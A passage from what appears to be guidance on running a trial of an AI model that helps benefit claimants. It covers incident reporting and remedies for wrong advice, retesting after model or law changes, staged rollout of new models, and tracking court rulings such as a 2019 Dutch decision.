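Claimants, advisers and tribunal staff need an easy way to report mistakes during the trial and afterwards. An incident report should include the agency's letter, the assistant's answer, the software version, the harm done or narrowly avoided, and any deadline still running. The operator should first try to repair the case, for example by helping the claimant file late. It should then find everyone who received the same wrong answer and contact them before their deadlines pass.

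People seldom report wrong advice that they believe, so the assistant may be making many mistakes even if few are reported. Staff should phone a random sample of people who stopped using the assistant and ask what happened.

### Retesting after a change of model or law

The assistant may change before an appeal it helped to start is decided. The government guidance tells evaluators to state which AI model they tested and to repeat their evaluation as the service changes. The operator can keep the same version throughout the trial if its supplier allows this. Otherwise, it should log every change and treat the model, the code, the legal sources and the adviser's check as one service. The trial then shows whether that service helped people, but it can't guarantee that later versions will.

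A new model should pass a fresh set of hidden test cases before any claimant uses it. The operator can then give it to a randomly chosen tenth of new users while the rest get the old one. Late filings and advisers' corrections may reveal a serious problem within weeks, long before the first appeals finish.

A change in the law requires new tests even if the software stays the same. When benefit rates change, testers should give the assistant matching letters dated just before and just after the change. Court rulings can also change the law without much warning. Somebody with legal training should watch for them, update the sources and identify claimants whose chances have changed, including people the assistant had advised not to challenge a decision. After the Dutch court accepted the proportionality argument in October 2019, for example, a parent who had given up the year before would have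 needed to hear that her case might now succeed.
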